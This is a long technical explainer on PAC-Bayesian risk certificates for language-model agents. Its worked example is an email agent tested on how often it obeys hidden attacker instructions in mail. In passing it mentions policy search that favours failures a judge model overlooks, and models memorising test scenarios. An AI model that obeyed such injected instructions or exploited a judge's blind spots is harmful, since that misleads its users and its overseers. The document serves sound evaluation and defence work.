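An agent's episode also contains its tools' replies. Deterministic tools, such as a search of a stored inbox, add no randomness. The scenario, the policy and the noise for all turns determine the agent's first action, which determines the first reply, which in turn determines the second action, so the whole episode is again a function of scenario, noise and policy. Zhu and colleagues require a limit on the number of turns and otherwise reuse the proof unchanged. In one of their test environments, a model can query a database for up to five turns before answering.

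Tools can be random if their randomness also comes from an external noise variable η, whose distribution must not depend on the policy. The data point then includes η as well. For example, a simulated colleague who answers the agent's emails can be another language model, because the Gumbel construction also applies to that model's tokens.

Zhu and colleagues exclude live tool interfaces and environments that shift between training and deployment. A web search in March may return a page that did not exist in February, and a single outage can spoil a hundred episodes, which makes them dependent. Recording the tools' replies helps only if the agent's queries are in the recording. A valid sample requires a frozen copy of the mailbox and web pages, or a simulator that can answer any query, and the certificate then applies to that copy or simulator.

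### One long run

Some agents never restart. An assistant that watches an inbox all year produces one long history, so counting episodes would give n = 1. Three approaches extract more from such data, but each has a drawback.

Martingale bounds suit an agent that handles separate tasks but carries notes from one to the next. A martingale is a running total whose expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far. Let R_i be the expected loss on task i given everything before it, and ℓ_i the loss that follows. The differences R_i − ℓ_i add up to a martingale, and a conditional form of Hoeffding's inequality leads to the following bound for any λ > 0 fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

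average of R_i ≤ average of ℓ_i + (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)) / (λn) + λ/8

where both averages also run over policies drawn from Q. With 200 failures in 10,000 tasks, zero divergence and λ = 0.05, the limit is 3.2%, as good as Hoeffding's for independent episodes. But it applies to the average over the test period. If the agent's notes raised its risk from 0% in the first half to 4% in the second, the average would be 2% and the certificate would be correct, although the agent that goes into service has a risk of 4%.

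Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, argue that martingales fit reinforcement learning poorly, because one first has to construct them from quantities such as prediction errors. They work with Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Such a chain may gradually forget where it started, and its mixing time measures how fast. For each ε, let t(ε) be the number of steps after which the state distributions from any two starting points differ by at most ε. Their bound uses

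τ = the smallest value over ε of t(ε) · ((2 − ε)/(1 − ε))²

which is never below 4. For n trajectories of H steps, rewards between 0 and R_max, and a discount factor γ that shrinks each later reward, the expected return falls below the observed return by at most

√( τ · (KL(Q||P) + ln(√2/δ)) · R_max² · (1 − γ^(2H)) / (n · (1 − γ²)) )

with probability at least 1 − δ.

Zitouni and colleagues trained simulated walking robots and collected 100 rollouts of 500 steps at each update of the bound, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. With that many rollouts and zero divergence, the mixing bound's penalty is 2.3% of the largest possible return if the mixing time τ is 4 steps, and 37% if τ is 1,000. McAllester's bound counts each rollout as one observation, so it doesn't need a mixing time, and its penalty is 16%. The mixing bound has the smaller penalty only if τ is below about 200 steps.

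τ is unknown, so Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards decays, and keep the largest estimate so far. Overestimating τ only loosens the certificate, but underestimating it makes the certificate tighter than the data justify. When they set τ by hand to values between 1 and 1,000 on one robot, the certificates loosened as τ increased but remained informative. Walking robots are a favourable case because they repeat the same stride and collect a reward at every step.

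A language agent's environment would have to meet much stricter conditions. The state must include everything that influences the next step, including the whole context, the mailbox and any stored notes. The influence of past states must also fade over time, which doesn't happen if the agent keeps its full history in context, has deleted an account, or has saved an attacker's instruction to its permanent memory. τ would also be hard to estimate. If failures are rare, the log may contain long stretches of zeros, and their correlation cannot be used to estimate how long a failure would last once it began. A developer could remove the influence of the past by clearing the agent's context and restoring the mailbox every night, but then each day would be an episode and the ordinary bound would apply.

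The third approach is thinning, which keeps only some of the steps. In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots for up to 300,000 steps, froze each policy and ran it for 100 episodes. They then fitted a neural network to predict the policy's future return and computed a PAC-Bayesian bound, with δ = 0.025, on the network's squared error. Their method splits the episodes into portions of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50, and uses the posterior from each portion as the prior for the next. For one fully trained policy of the four-legged Ant robot, the normalised error on 100 new episodes was 0.040. The method gave a bound of 0.073, compared with 0.101 using a prior chosen without data and 0.057 using a simpler scheme that splits the data in half. The simpler scheme gave a smaller bound than repeated splitting for nine of the ten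 fully trained Ant and Half-Cheetah policies, although Tasdighi and colleagues credit repeated splitting with the tightest results. The method's bound can be very loose for poorly trained policies. One early Hopper policy had an error of 0.155 and a bound of 2.850.

These certificates limit the error of a forecast, so a robot that performs badly but predictably could still have a tight certificate. They also depend on treating every fifth step (every third for some robots) as an independent observation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from one step is five new rewards plus 0.95 times the return from five steps later, so neighbouring observations are nearly duplicates. The bounds stayed above the errors on new episodes, which is encouraging for these robots, but the theorem does not justify them. A developer who kept every fifth step of an email agent's log and treated those steps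 as independent would repeat the mistake of counting 10,000 steps as 10,000 observations.

### Logs from an older agent

A company that already runs an email agent has thousands of logged episodes, and may want to use them to certify a new agent before it handles any mail. Importance weighting makes this possible in principle. If the old policy b produced the logs and π is the new policy, each episode receives the weight

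w = product over the agent's actions of π(action | history) / b(action | history)

The probabilities of the tools' replies cancel in w because both agents use the same tools. The expected value of the average of w · ℓ over the logs is the new agent's risk, provided the old agent had some chance of doing anything the new one might do. The logs come from b whichever new policy the developer evaluates, so the same sample works for all policies, and a PAC-Bayesian bound can hold for every Q at once.

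However, the weighted loss w · ℓ must be bounded. If the weights never exceed M, the developer can divide the weighted loss by M, apply the bound and multiply the resulting limit by M. With 10,000 logged episodes, a weighted failure rate of 2%, zero divergence and M = 10, McAllester's form gives a limit of 22%, compared with 4.0% for direct tests of the new agent. The binary form gives 4.4%, compared with 2.6% for direct tests.

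However, M = 10 is optimistic for text. If the new policy makes each of 500 tokens 1% more probable than the old one, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and the binary limit rises to 18%. At 2% per token, the weight is about 20,000.

Practitioners often clip large weights to a maximum, and Zitouni and colleagues suggest this as one way to meet their boundedness assumption. Clipping is safe for returns because it can only understate the new policy's return. For failures, however, it makes the new agent look less risky than it is. The developer can instead weight successes, compute a lower limit on the success rate, and subtract it from one to get an upper limit on the failure rate. With M = 10 and a weighted success rate of 98%, the upper limit is 14%, three times the figure for weights that are truly below 10.

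The logs must also record the probability of each action under the old agent's actual decoding settings. If the old agent always picked the most probable token, its logs are useless for evaluating a policy that would act differently. A company that keeps only the episodes users complained about no longer has a random sample.

Randomising at a higher level avoids the product of token probabilities. Suppose the old system picked one of three system prompts uniformly at random for each episode. A new agent that chooses among the same three prompts based on the type of email then has weights of at most 3, however long the episodes are. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit problem. The new agent can use only prompts that the old system already used, but that may be enough for a modest change.

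### Who decides what counts as a failure

A bound applies to the recorded loss. For the email agent, a program can check the tool calls and record a failure if the agent sent a file to the attacker's address. A person or a judge model has to check for other failures, such as a summary that leaves out a deadline. The developer can choose a loss for the certificate that differs from the training objective. In their database task, Zhu and colleagues trained with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 but computed the bound on whether the answer was correct. As with the prior, the developer has to choose this loss before the test.

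If the judge makes mistakes, the true risk is

true risk = judged risk + P(judge misses a failure) − P(judge raises a false alarm)

If the judge catches 80% of real failures, a certificate of 4.8% on judged failures implies an upper bound of 4.8/0.8, or 6.0%, on real failures. More episodes would bring the certificate closer to the judged risk but would not reduce the judge's errors.

The figure of 80% may no longer hold after the search for a good policy. A developer who tries thousands of prompts and keeps the one with the fewest recorded failures will tend to pick prompts whose failures the judge overlooks. The remedy is to have people check the judge on fresh episodes from the chosen policy. Suppose they review 1,000 episodes and find five failures that the judge missed. Because the policy is now fixed, a standard tail bound limits the rate of missed failures to 1.3% at 95% confidence.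 Adding this to the certificate bounds the total failure rate at 6.1%, at 90% confidence.

Tang and colleagues analyse the same problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's preferences and a language model then learns to score well on it. They divide the difference between the measured and the true objective into three parts. One is the sampling error, which comes from testing on finitely many prompts and runs and is the only part that contains KL(Q||P) in their PAC-Bayesian theorem. Another is the clipping error, which arises because RLHF usually penalises the model for differing from a reference model and cuts off extreme values of that penalty. A certificate on failures alone contains no such penalty, so it has no clipping error.

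The remaining part, the reward shift error, concerns anyone who uses a learned judge. Tang and colleagues limit it by

√(1 + χ²) · √(mean squared error of the reward model on its training data)

where χ² measures how far the responses of the new policy have moved from those in the reward model's training data. The formula follows from reweighting the training data to look like the new policy's responses and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and 1 + χ² is the average squared weight. If the reward model is typically off by 0.05 and the policy has not moved, the error is at most 5 percentage points. If the policy now produces only a quarter of the responses in the training data, each with four times its former probability, the average squared weight is 4 and the limit doubles to 10 points. Neither factor shrinks as the number of test prompts grows.

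This has limited value for computing a certificate. Tang and colleagues note that the reward model's squared error is usually not observable from preference data, since people only say which of two answers they prefer. The factor for the shift also grows the same way importance weights do. If each of 500 tokens multiplied the average squared weight by 1.01, the factor would be 12, and a typical error of 0.05 would allow a gap of 60 points. Reviewing 1,000 of the new agent's own episodes avoids both problems.

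A judge that makes no errors can still score outputs against the wrong standard. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) distinguish the user's loss, which measures how far the system's output distribution is from the one the user wants, from the system's loss, which measures how well the system fits its own data. They show that the user's loss has a floor whenever safety rules forbid the ideal output. In their example, a clinician wants a calibrated probability that a patient needs urgent care, but the system may not state a probability above some cap. If the right answer is 90% and the cap is 60%, the best permitted answer has a KL divergence of 0.23 nats from the ideal one, and more data cannot reduce it. Their losses are logarithmic and therefore unbounded, so their PAC-Bayesian bounds need an extra assumption about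 how rarely extreme values occur.

The email agent's risk can have a similar floor with an ordinary 0-1 loss. Suppose a rule requires the agent to ask before forwarding any attachment, and in 3% of scenarios the user wanted the attachment sent without being asked. If the loss counts asking as a failure, no permitted policy has a risk below 3%. Vague requests have a similar effect, because two users may both write "deal with the urgent mail" and want different things, and an agent that sees only those words will fail one of them.

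The opposite mistake is to count only obeyed attacker instructions as failures. An agent that ignores all mail would then have no failures, and with 10,000 episodes and zero divergence the binary form gives it a limit of 0.08%. A developer can detect such an agent by certifying a second loss that records whether the agent completed the user's task. Splitting δ equally between the two certificates adds only 0.7 nats to each numerator, which at 100 nats raises the email agent's limit by about 0.01 percentage points.

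## Choosing a prior and a posterior over policies

Once the developer has the episodes and their losses, only KL(Q||P) is still needed to compute the bound. Its value depends on whether the prior covers a list of prompts, every possible text, the real-valued weights of an adapter (a small set of trained weight changes added to a frozen base model), or every file that a fixed program can turn into an adapter. For the email agent, which failed in 2% of 10,000 episodes, the binary KL limit ranges from 2.9% to almost 100% depending on this choice.

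### Prompts from a menu or from a language model

If the developer lists K prompts before the test and gives them equal prior weights, a point mass on any one of them has a KL divergence of ln K nats from the prior, as in the earlier example with 1,000 prompts. The email agent's binary KL limit is 2.9% with 1,000 prompts and 3.1% with a million. This approach doesn't work for prompts that an optimiser writes after reading the failures, because they had no prior weight.

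A language model can serve as the prior in that case, since it assigns a probability to every text. The developer multiplies the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, including the marker that ends the text, and a point mass on the prompt costs

KL(Q||P) = −ln P(prompt)

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, credit this approach to Akinwande and colleagues, who used large datasets to obtain tight bounds for an image classifier's prompts in 2023. Madras and colleagues tried it on hate speech detection with only 150 to 300 labelled comments. An automatic optimiser edited the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash over 200 steps, usually with the bound as its objective. To make sensible prompts more probable, they gave the scoring model a "meta-prompt" about the task before it scored them. Their bounds hold with 90% confidence.

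| Prompt | Meta-prompt | KL in nats | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | None | 39.6 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 198% |
| Handwritten | Task description | 26.9 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 150% |
| Optimised for accuracy | Task description | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Optimised for the bound | None | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88% |
| Optimised for the bound | Task description | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |
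| Optimised for the bound | Learned from earlier prompts | 28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 70% |

The prompt with the best bound was "Is this hate speech?" The prompt optimised for accuracy, a long definition with a list of protected characteristics, had the lowest training error but did worse on the test set than the short question. This suggests that the penalty discourages overfitting, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap.

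A bound of 47% is of little use for a classifier with a test error of 11%, but it is loose partly because Madras and colleagues used the approximate rule with √(2rB) + 2B. For the same prompt, the exact binary KL form gives 37% with the 160 comments they report, and 31% with the roughly 260 implied by their figure of 47%. The bounds may also be invalid. Their optimiser tests promising prompts on more comments, so n depends on the results, whereas the theorem requires an n fixed in advance. The learned meta-prompt also came from an earlier run on the same task, so the bound in the last row holds only if that run used different comments, and they do not say whether it did.

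In the email example, a prompt with a KL term of 17.4 nats gives a limit of 3.2%, and one with a KL term of 83.3 nats gives 4.5%. Agents' system prompts are much longer than these. At 3 nats per token, a new 500-token prompt would have a KL term of 1,500 nats, which raises the limit to 19.8%. Keeping the existing prompt and counting only the edit makes the term much smaller. Adding a 25-token warning at one of 30 possible places gives 75 + ln 30, or about 78 nats, for a limit of 4.4%.

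### Posteriors that spread their weight

A posterior can also cover several prompts. If Q is uniform over k of them, KL(Q||P) is the average of their individual costs minus ln k, so ten prompts that cost 20 nats each cost 17.7 nats together. The developer can also weight policies by their results:

Q(π) proportional to P(π) · e^(−λ · r(π))

For a given λ > 0, this posterior minimises r(Q) + KL(Q||P)/λ. In the earlier example, system prompts A, B and C failed in 5%, 3% and 2% of episodes. Setting λ = 100 gives them weights of 7%, 25% and 68%, while λ = 2,900 puts almost all the weight on C.

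The formula resembles Bayes' rule, but the exponential factor is not a likelihood. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) explains why a likelihood would not help. The paper studies controllers for systems such as robots, where the data are random disturbances. The disturbances are equally probable whichever controller is running, so Bayes' rule would leave the prior unchanged. The same is true of the emails in an agent's inbox, since the choice of system prompt does not affect which ones arrive.

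For adapter weights, the usual construction adds Gaussian noise. The prior is a Gaussian distribution around the starting weights w₀ with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the posterior is the same distribution moved to the trained weights w. At a point x, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is (|x − w₀|² − |x − w|²)/(2σ²). For d weights, the two squared distances average |w − w₀|² + dσ² and dσ² under Q, so

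KL(Q||P) = |w − w₀|² / (2σ²)

For a given σ, the KL divergence depends on how far training moves the weights, not on how many there are. Suppose training moves each of 1,000 weights by 0.01, for a squared distance of 0.1. With σ = 0.01, the KL divergence is 500 nats and the limit on the email agent's failure rate is about 10%. With σ = 0.05, the divergence falls to 20 nats, but the agent runs with much noisier weights. If it still fails in 2% of episodes, the limit is 3.2%, and if the noise raises failures to 4%, the limit is 5.7%. The developer has to fix σ in advance, or list several values in advance and add a penalty to the bound for choosing among them, as with a menu.

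Lamb and colleagues avoid this posterior partly because its empirical risk r(Q) is an average over infinitely many noisy agents, so the developer can only estimate it by sampling. If the developer draws one agent at random for each scenario and observes 2% failures, r(Q) is at most 2.5% at 99% confidence, and the bound must use 2.5% instead of 2%.

### Paying by the bit

A Gaussian prior gives any exact set of weights a probability of zero, so a posterior that puts all its probability on one adapter would have an infinite divergence from the prior. A prior over the files that encode adapters avoids this. Suppose a fixed program, the decoder, turns strings of bits into adapters, and the code is prefix-free, meaning that no valid string is the beginning of another. The developer can then give an adapter whose string has L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L).

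By Kraft's inequality, these weights add up to at most one. An endless sequence of fair coin tosses, written as bits, starts with a given string of L bits with probability 2^(−L). It cannot start with two different valid strings, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most one. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 get weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

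The Solomonoff prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, applies the same idea to the shortest possible description:

P(h) = 2^(−K(h)) / Z

K(h) is the length of the shortest prefix-free program that makes the decoder produce the adapter h, and Z is the sum of 2^(−K) over all adapters. No algorithm can compute K(h) in general. But any file that actually reproduces h is at least as long as the shortest one, and Z is at most one by Kraft's inequality. For a point mass on h, this gives

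KL(Q||P) = K(h) · ln 2 + ln Z ≤ L(h) · ln 2

where L(h) is the length of the file the developer really has.

An ordinary file is not prefix-free, because a decoder reading a stream of bits cannot tell where the file ends. The developer has to state its length first, and that costs extra. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this route to bound the errors of pretrained models, and charged C · ln 2 + 2 · ln C nats for a file of C bits. Lamb and colleagues use a shorter code for the length, the Elias delta code, which takes

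⌊log₂ C⌋ + 2 · ⌊log₂(⌊log₂ C⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 bits

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For an 80-bit file this is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 bits, which makes 91 bits or 63 nats in total. For a file of one million bits, the length takes only 28 bits.

The file must contain everything the decoder needs that the developer chose using the sample. A base model and system prompt fixed before the test add no bits to the file. Neither does a learning rate, even if the developer tuned it on the sample, because the decoder doesn't need it to rebuild the adapter. The sampling temperature and the set of tools affect the deployed agent, so if the developer picked them after the test from eight temperatures and four sets of tools, recording the choice takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

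### Adapters of a few hundred bits

The standard adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes a weight matrix W to W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest version trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is still too many for a useful certificate. The smallest LoRA adapter that Lamb and colleagues trained on a model with a billion parameters still took 810,384 bits after they reduced each number to two bits and compressed the file.

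Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which can go down to a single trained number. It starts from a singular value decomposition, which splits W into directions and the strength with which W acts along each. TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest and changes W to

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

U and V hold the directions, Σ holds their strengths, and all three can be computed from the frozen weights. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random but fixed, so a decoder can regenerate them from a seed. Training changes only the u numbers in v, and several weight matrices can share the same v.

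Morris and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 parameters. They argue that supervised training makes the model absorb every detail of the solutions, relevant or not, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt.

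Morris and colleagues suggest that the mathematical knowledge is already in the model and the 26 bytes only have to change the style of its answers. In their comparison on several benchmarks, which takes its baselines from another study, the untrained model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-number version scores 91.8%, so much of the larger gain may depend on the test format. Llama models hardly improved with fewer than five trained numbers. All the tasks were mathematical, and resisting hidden instructions in email may take a larger change.

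Trained parameters normally take 16 or 32 bits each. Quantisation replaces each with the nearest of a few allowed values. With two bits, Lamb and colleagues allow −s, 0 and s, where s is a scale stored in the file. If the largest parameter is 0.30, the smallest scale that avoids cutting anything off is 0.30/1.5 = 0.20. The parameters 0.30, −0.12, 0.05 and 0.02 then become 0.20, −0.20, 0 and 0. A smaller scale may preserve more of the small parameters but make the large ones less accurate, so Lamb and colleagues search for the scale with the least total squared error. For their two-bit adapters, the search reduced the average rise in empirical risk caused by quantisation from 12.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

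In adapters this small, the scales can take more space than the weights. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier, has 32 layers. With one trained two-bit number per layer, the weights need 64 bits. If every layer has its own 16-bit scale, the scales need another 512 bits, for 576 in total. LoRA-GT, which Lamb and colleagues introduced, uses one scale for the whole model and needs only 80 bits. Their file also records the random seed, a bit that shows whether the file is compressed, and up to five bits for the choice of settings. With a small seed, these add about 16 bits and raise the email agent's limit by 0.2 percentage points.

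The table below leaves out those extras. It uses the Elias code for the length and assumes that the email agent fails in 2% of episodes whichever adapter it has.

| Adapter | File size in bits | KL(Q\|\|P) in nats | Binary KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-GT with one shared scale | 80 | 63 | 4.1% |
| TinyLoRA with 13 numbers at 16 bits | 208 | 154 | 5.6% |
| One number and one scale per layer | 576 | 410 | 8.9% |
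| Programming adapter of Zhu and colleagues | 3,426 | 2,387 | 27.2% |
| One million bits, about the smallest LoRA | 1,000,000 | 693,167 | practically 100% |

With the million-bit adapter, McAllester's form gives a limit of 591%, and the developer would need about 57 million episodes to certify a risk of 5%. The 80-bit adapter's coarser scale may raise its failure rate, but its limit would stay below that of the 576-bit adapter with 2% failures until its own failure rate reached 5.7%.

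A larger sample allows a larger file for the same penalty. Zhu and colleagues trained 3,984 numbers and rounded them to five levels. A fixed-length code needs three bits for each number, or 11,952 bits. In their programming adapter, more than 80% of the numbers fell on a single level near zero, so a code that gives common levels shorter strings needed 3,342 bits. The values of the five levels took another 80 bits, and the choice of how many levels to use took four. They had about half a million programming tasks. Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), an account of the same work from the investment firm that supported it, gives a limit of a few kilobytes for a sample of that size to keep the penalty near 10 percentage points. For 10,000 episodes, the same penalty in McAllester's form allows about 33 bytes.

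The budget applies only to the final file. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with a much larger LoRA adapter, then trained the small adapter to imitate it. The teacher adds nothing to the KL divergence, because the decoder can rebuild the small adapter without it.

### What the prior may depend on

The developer must fix the prior, the decoder and the base model without using the sample in the bound. Lamb and colleagues point out that these choices may still depend on the distribution the sample comes from. For example, a developer who knows attackers' tricks can put more prior weight on prompts that warn about them, and the base model may have learned from millions of emails like those in the sample.

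A developer can use some of the test data to choose the prior and compute the bound on the rest. Madras and colleagues give a theorem in which m of the n examples shape the prior and the penalty depends on the remaining n − m. Suppose the email developer uses 2,000 episodes to find a good starting prompt and computes the bound on the other 8,000. If this reduces the divergence from 100 to 20 nats, the limit falls from 4.8% to 3.4%. If the divergence stays above about 78 nats, the split raises the limit. The developer may use all 10,000 episodes to choose the posterior, but must calculate the empirical risk in the bound from the 8,000 alone.

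The rule also applies to the base model's training. Suppose the 10,000 scenarios were on a public website and the base model memorised them. The agent might then obey none of the hidden instructions in the test but 5% of those in new mail. If the developer leaves the model unchanged, the reported divergence is zero and the limit is 0.08%. The theorem does not apply, however, because the prior depends on the sample through the base model. Including the base model's weights in the divergence would restore validity, but they take gigabytes to describe, so the limit would be useless.

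Test questions in the base model's training data are a real concern for published certificates. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of their benchmarks being in their base models' training data, which does not rule it out. Zhu and colleagues certified adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model, partly on questions from MMLU and ARC, which had been public for years. Morris and colleagues think Qwen models may do so well with tiny adapters because they saw similar examples in pretraining. That would not harm the bound unless the examples included copies of the test questions. A developer of an email agent can avoid the problem by writing new scenarios after the base model's release and keeping them private.

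### The other KL, in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers who train models with human feedback already monitor a KL divergence, and it is tempting to put that number into the bound. It measures something else. The training penalty compares the outputs of the new policy π with those of a reference policy π_ref on the same input x, and averages over inputs:

average over x of KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) )

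KL(Q||P) compares two distributions over policies, and so accounts for how the developer selected π. It can differ greatly from the divergence between two agents' outputs. Suppose the reference agent obeys hidden instructions 5% of the time on every scenario, and the trained agent has memorised the 10,000 test scenarios. On those, the trained agent acts as the reference agent does when it does not obey. On all other mail, the two agents behave identically. The output divergence is −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats, on each test scenario and zero elsewhere. With 0.051 in place of KL(Q||P) and no failures in the test, the binary form would certify a risk of 0.08%, although the true risk is 5%.

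With a valid prior, and on a sample where the bound holds, a posterior with empirical loss 0 and true loss 0.05 must satisfy kl(0, 0.05) ≤ (KL(Q||P) + 8.3)/10,000, so KL(Q||P) must be at least 505 nats. That is roughly the information needed to store what the agent memorised, which the output penalty does not measure.

Policies can also produce very different outputs while each has a small KL divergence from the prior. If the prior puts half its weight on a prompt that says to answer every email and half on one that says to forward every email, choosing either gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, although the two agents' outputs have almost nothing in common. Zhu and colleagues trained their teachers with no output penalty and still got small adapter files. A penalty on outputs may help keep training stable, but the certificate must be computed from the trained policy's prior weight or file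 size.

### Which agent the bound covers

The basic bound covers the Gibbs policy, which draws a policy at random from Q for each episode. This randomness may make an agent harder to attack, but most operators want to test one agent and keep it. The bound's usefulness to them depends on how they get that agent from Q.

Suppose the average risk over Q is certified to be at most 4.8%, and the operator draws one policy from Q and uses it permanently. That policy's risk could be much higher than the average. By Markov's inequality, the probability that its risk is at least a is at most 4.8%/a. Its risk could therefore be 9.6% or more with a probability of up to one half, and 48% or more with a probability of up to one tenth.

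A bound designed for single draws does much better. Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues use one because control engineers usually deploy a single controller. For losses between 0 and 1 and a λ fixed in advance, a policy π drawn from Q satisfies

R(π) ≤ r(π) + ( ln(Q(π)/P(π)) + ln(1/δ) )/λ + λ/(8n)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw together. If the drawn policy failed in 2% of the test episodes and its log-ratio is 100, then λ = 2,900 and δ = 0.05 give a limit of 9.2%. The log-ratio varies from draw to draw. For Gaussian noise with a divergence of 100 nats, its standard deviation is 14 nats.

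An operator can also run several policies and let them vote. Suppose each one ends the episode with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to send a file. The vote can be wrong only if policies with at least half of the weight in Q are wrong, so its risk is at most twice that of the Gibbs policy, here 9.6%. This argument fails if the policies vote on every step. The agent could then take a sequence of actions that no single policy would have taken, and testing the policies separately would not have measured its loss.

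A fixed policy needs no such correction if the posterior is a point mass on it. The 80-bit adapter's limit of 4.1% applies directly to the agent with that adapter, but not to the same agent with the weights from before quantisation, even if those weights perform better. Similarly, if a developer certifies a Gaussian posterior and then removes the noise, the certificate does not cover the deployed policy, which is the one at the centre of the posterior.

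## Certificates computed for language models, and the held-out alternative

The email agent's limits are worked examples, but researchers have computed real certificates for language models since 2023. The first covered predicting text, and later ones covered solving tasks and judging other models' answers. Before treating one as a precedent, a developer should check what the certificate counts as a failure and whether a plain test on held-out scenarios would have given a lower limit.

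### Predicting the next token

Lotfi and colleagues released the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in 2023. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and counted each document as one observation. The loss measured how badly the model predicted each next token, averaged over the document.

The usual loss for next-token prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, but the theorem requires one, so Lotfi and colleagues mixed the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With a 10% weight on the uniform distribution and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the loss on any token is at most about 18.9 bits. They also had to shorten the model's description, which they did with a method called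 SubLoRA. It starts from random weights that a decoder can regenerate, and trains a short vector that a fixed random matrix expands into LoRA weights. Only the short vector and a few settings count towards the description length.

| Upper limit on | SubLoRA | LoRA alone | Ordinary training | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of wrong next tokens | 96.41% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Rate at which the right token is outside the top 100 | 58.34% | 67.26% | 100% | 99.80% |
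| Loss per token, in bits | 12.12 | 13.09 | 70.76 | 15.62 |

A loss of 12.12 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 4,500 equally likely tokens. The ordinary model had a validation loss of 4.35 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 20, but its bound is far worse than random guessing because its weights take so many bits to describe. The SubLoRA model, the only one the method could certify, had a validation loss of 10.53 bits and often wrote ungrammatical text, so it was of little practical use.

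With a larger sample, a bound can stay non-vacuous for a model that takes more bits to describe. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) enlarged the sample by counting every token as an observation. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the researchers used a martingale bound, like the one for an email agent that carries notes between tasks. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B without changing the training, only reducing the weights to between two and four bits each.

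The size of the penalty depends heavily on whether the bound counts tokens or documents, as a rough calculation illustrates. Seventy billion weights at two bits each come to 97 billion nats, and the text collection in the study has 1.2 trillion tokens. With a uniform part of 10% and LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the penalty is about 3.6 bits per token, while random guessing has a loss of 15 bits per token. If the same text were divided into documents of 1,000 tokens and each document counted once, the penalty would be 115 bits.

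The gain in sample size restricts the bound to the average loss on contexts that occurred in the training text, with only the next token drawn afresh. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative because many tokens can plausibly follow a context. For a few GPT-2 models, their estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks. However, an email agent encounters a new inbox in every episode, and the bound does not cover contexts with hidden instructions the agent has never seen.

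Even a bound that covered new contexts would provide little information about an agent's conduct. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens per episode and gets one wrong has a token error rate of 0.1%, but it fails in every episode if that token decides whether it asks the user or sends the file. The loss also measures the wrong skill. The chat versions of LLaMA got looser bounds than the base versions because dialogue training made them worse at predicting web text, yet a developer choosing a model for an email agent would usually prefer a chat version.

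### Solving tasks that a program can check

Zhu and colleagues computed certificates for completing tasks rather than predicting text. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the model learns from the result. The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, and the certificates are lower bounds on accuracy, with δ = 0.05. They treated token sampling as external noise.

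Their pipeline has three stages. First, a teacher with a rank-64 LoRA adapter learns the task by reinforcement learning. The second stage is on-policy distillation, in which a student with a TinyLoRA adapter of 3,984 parameters writes its own answers and the teacher supplies a target for every token. This gives the student far more feedback than a single right-or-wrong mark at the end. The last stage rounds the student's parameters to five levels. The compressed students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their adapters were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

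The bounds were 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The penalties in the table are calculated from the paper's formula, its description lengths and its random subsample of 4,096 prompts with 64 runs each, and they match the reported range.

| Domain | Prompts | Adapter file in bits | Penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
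| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

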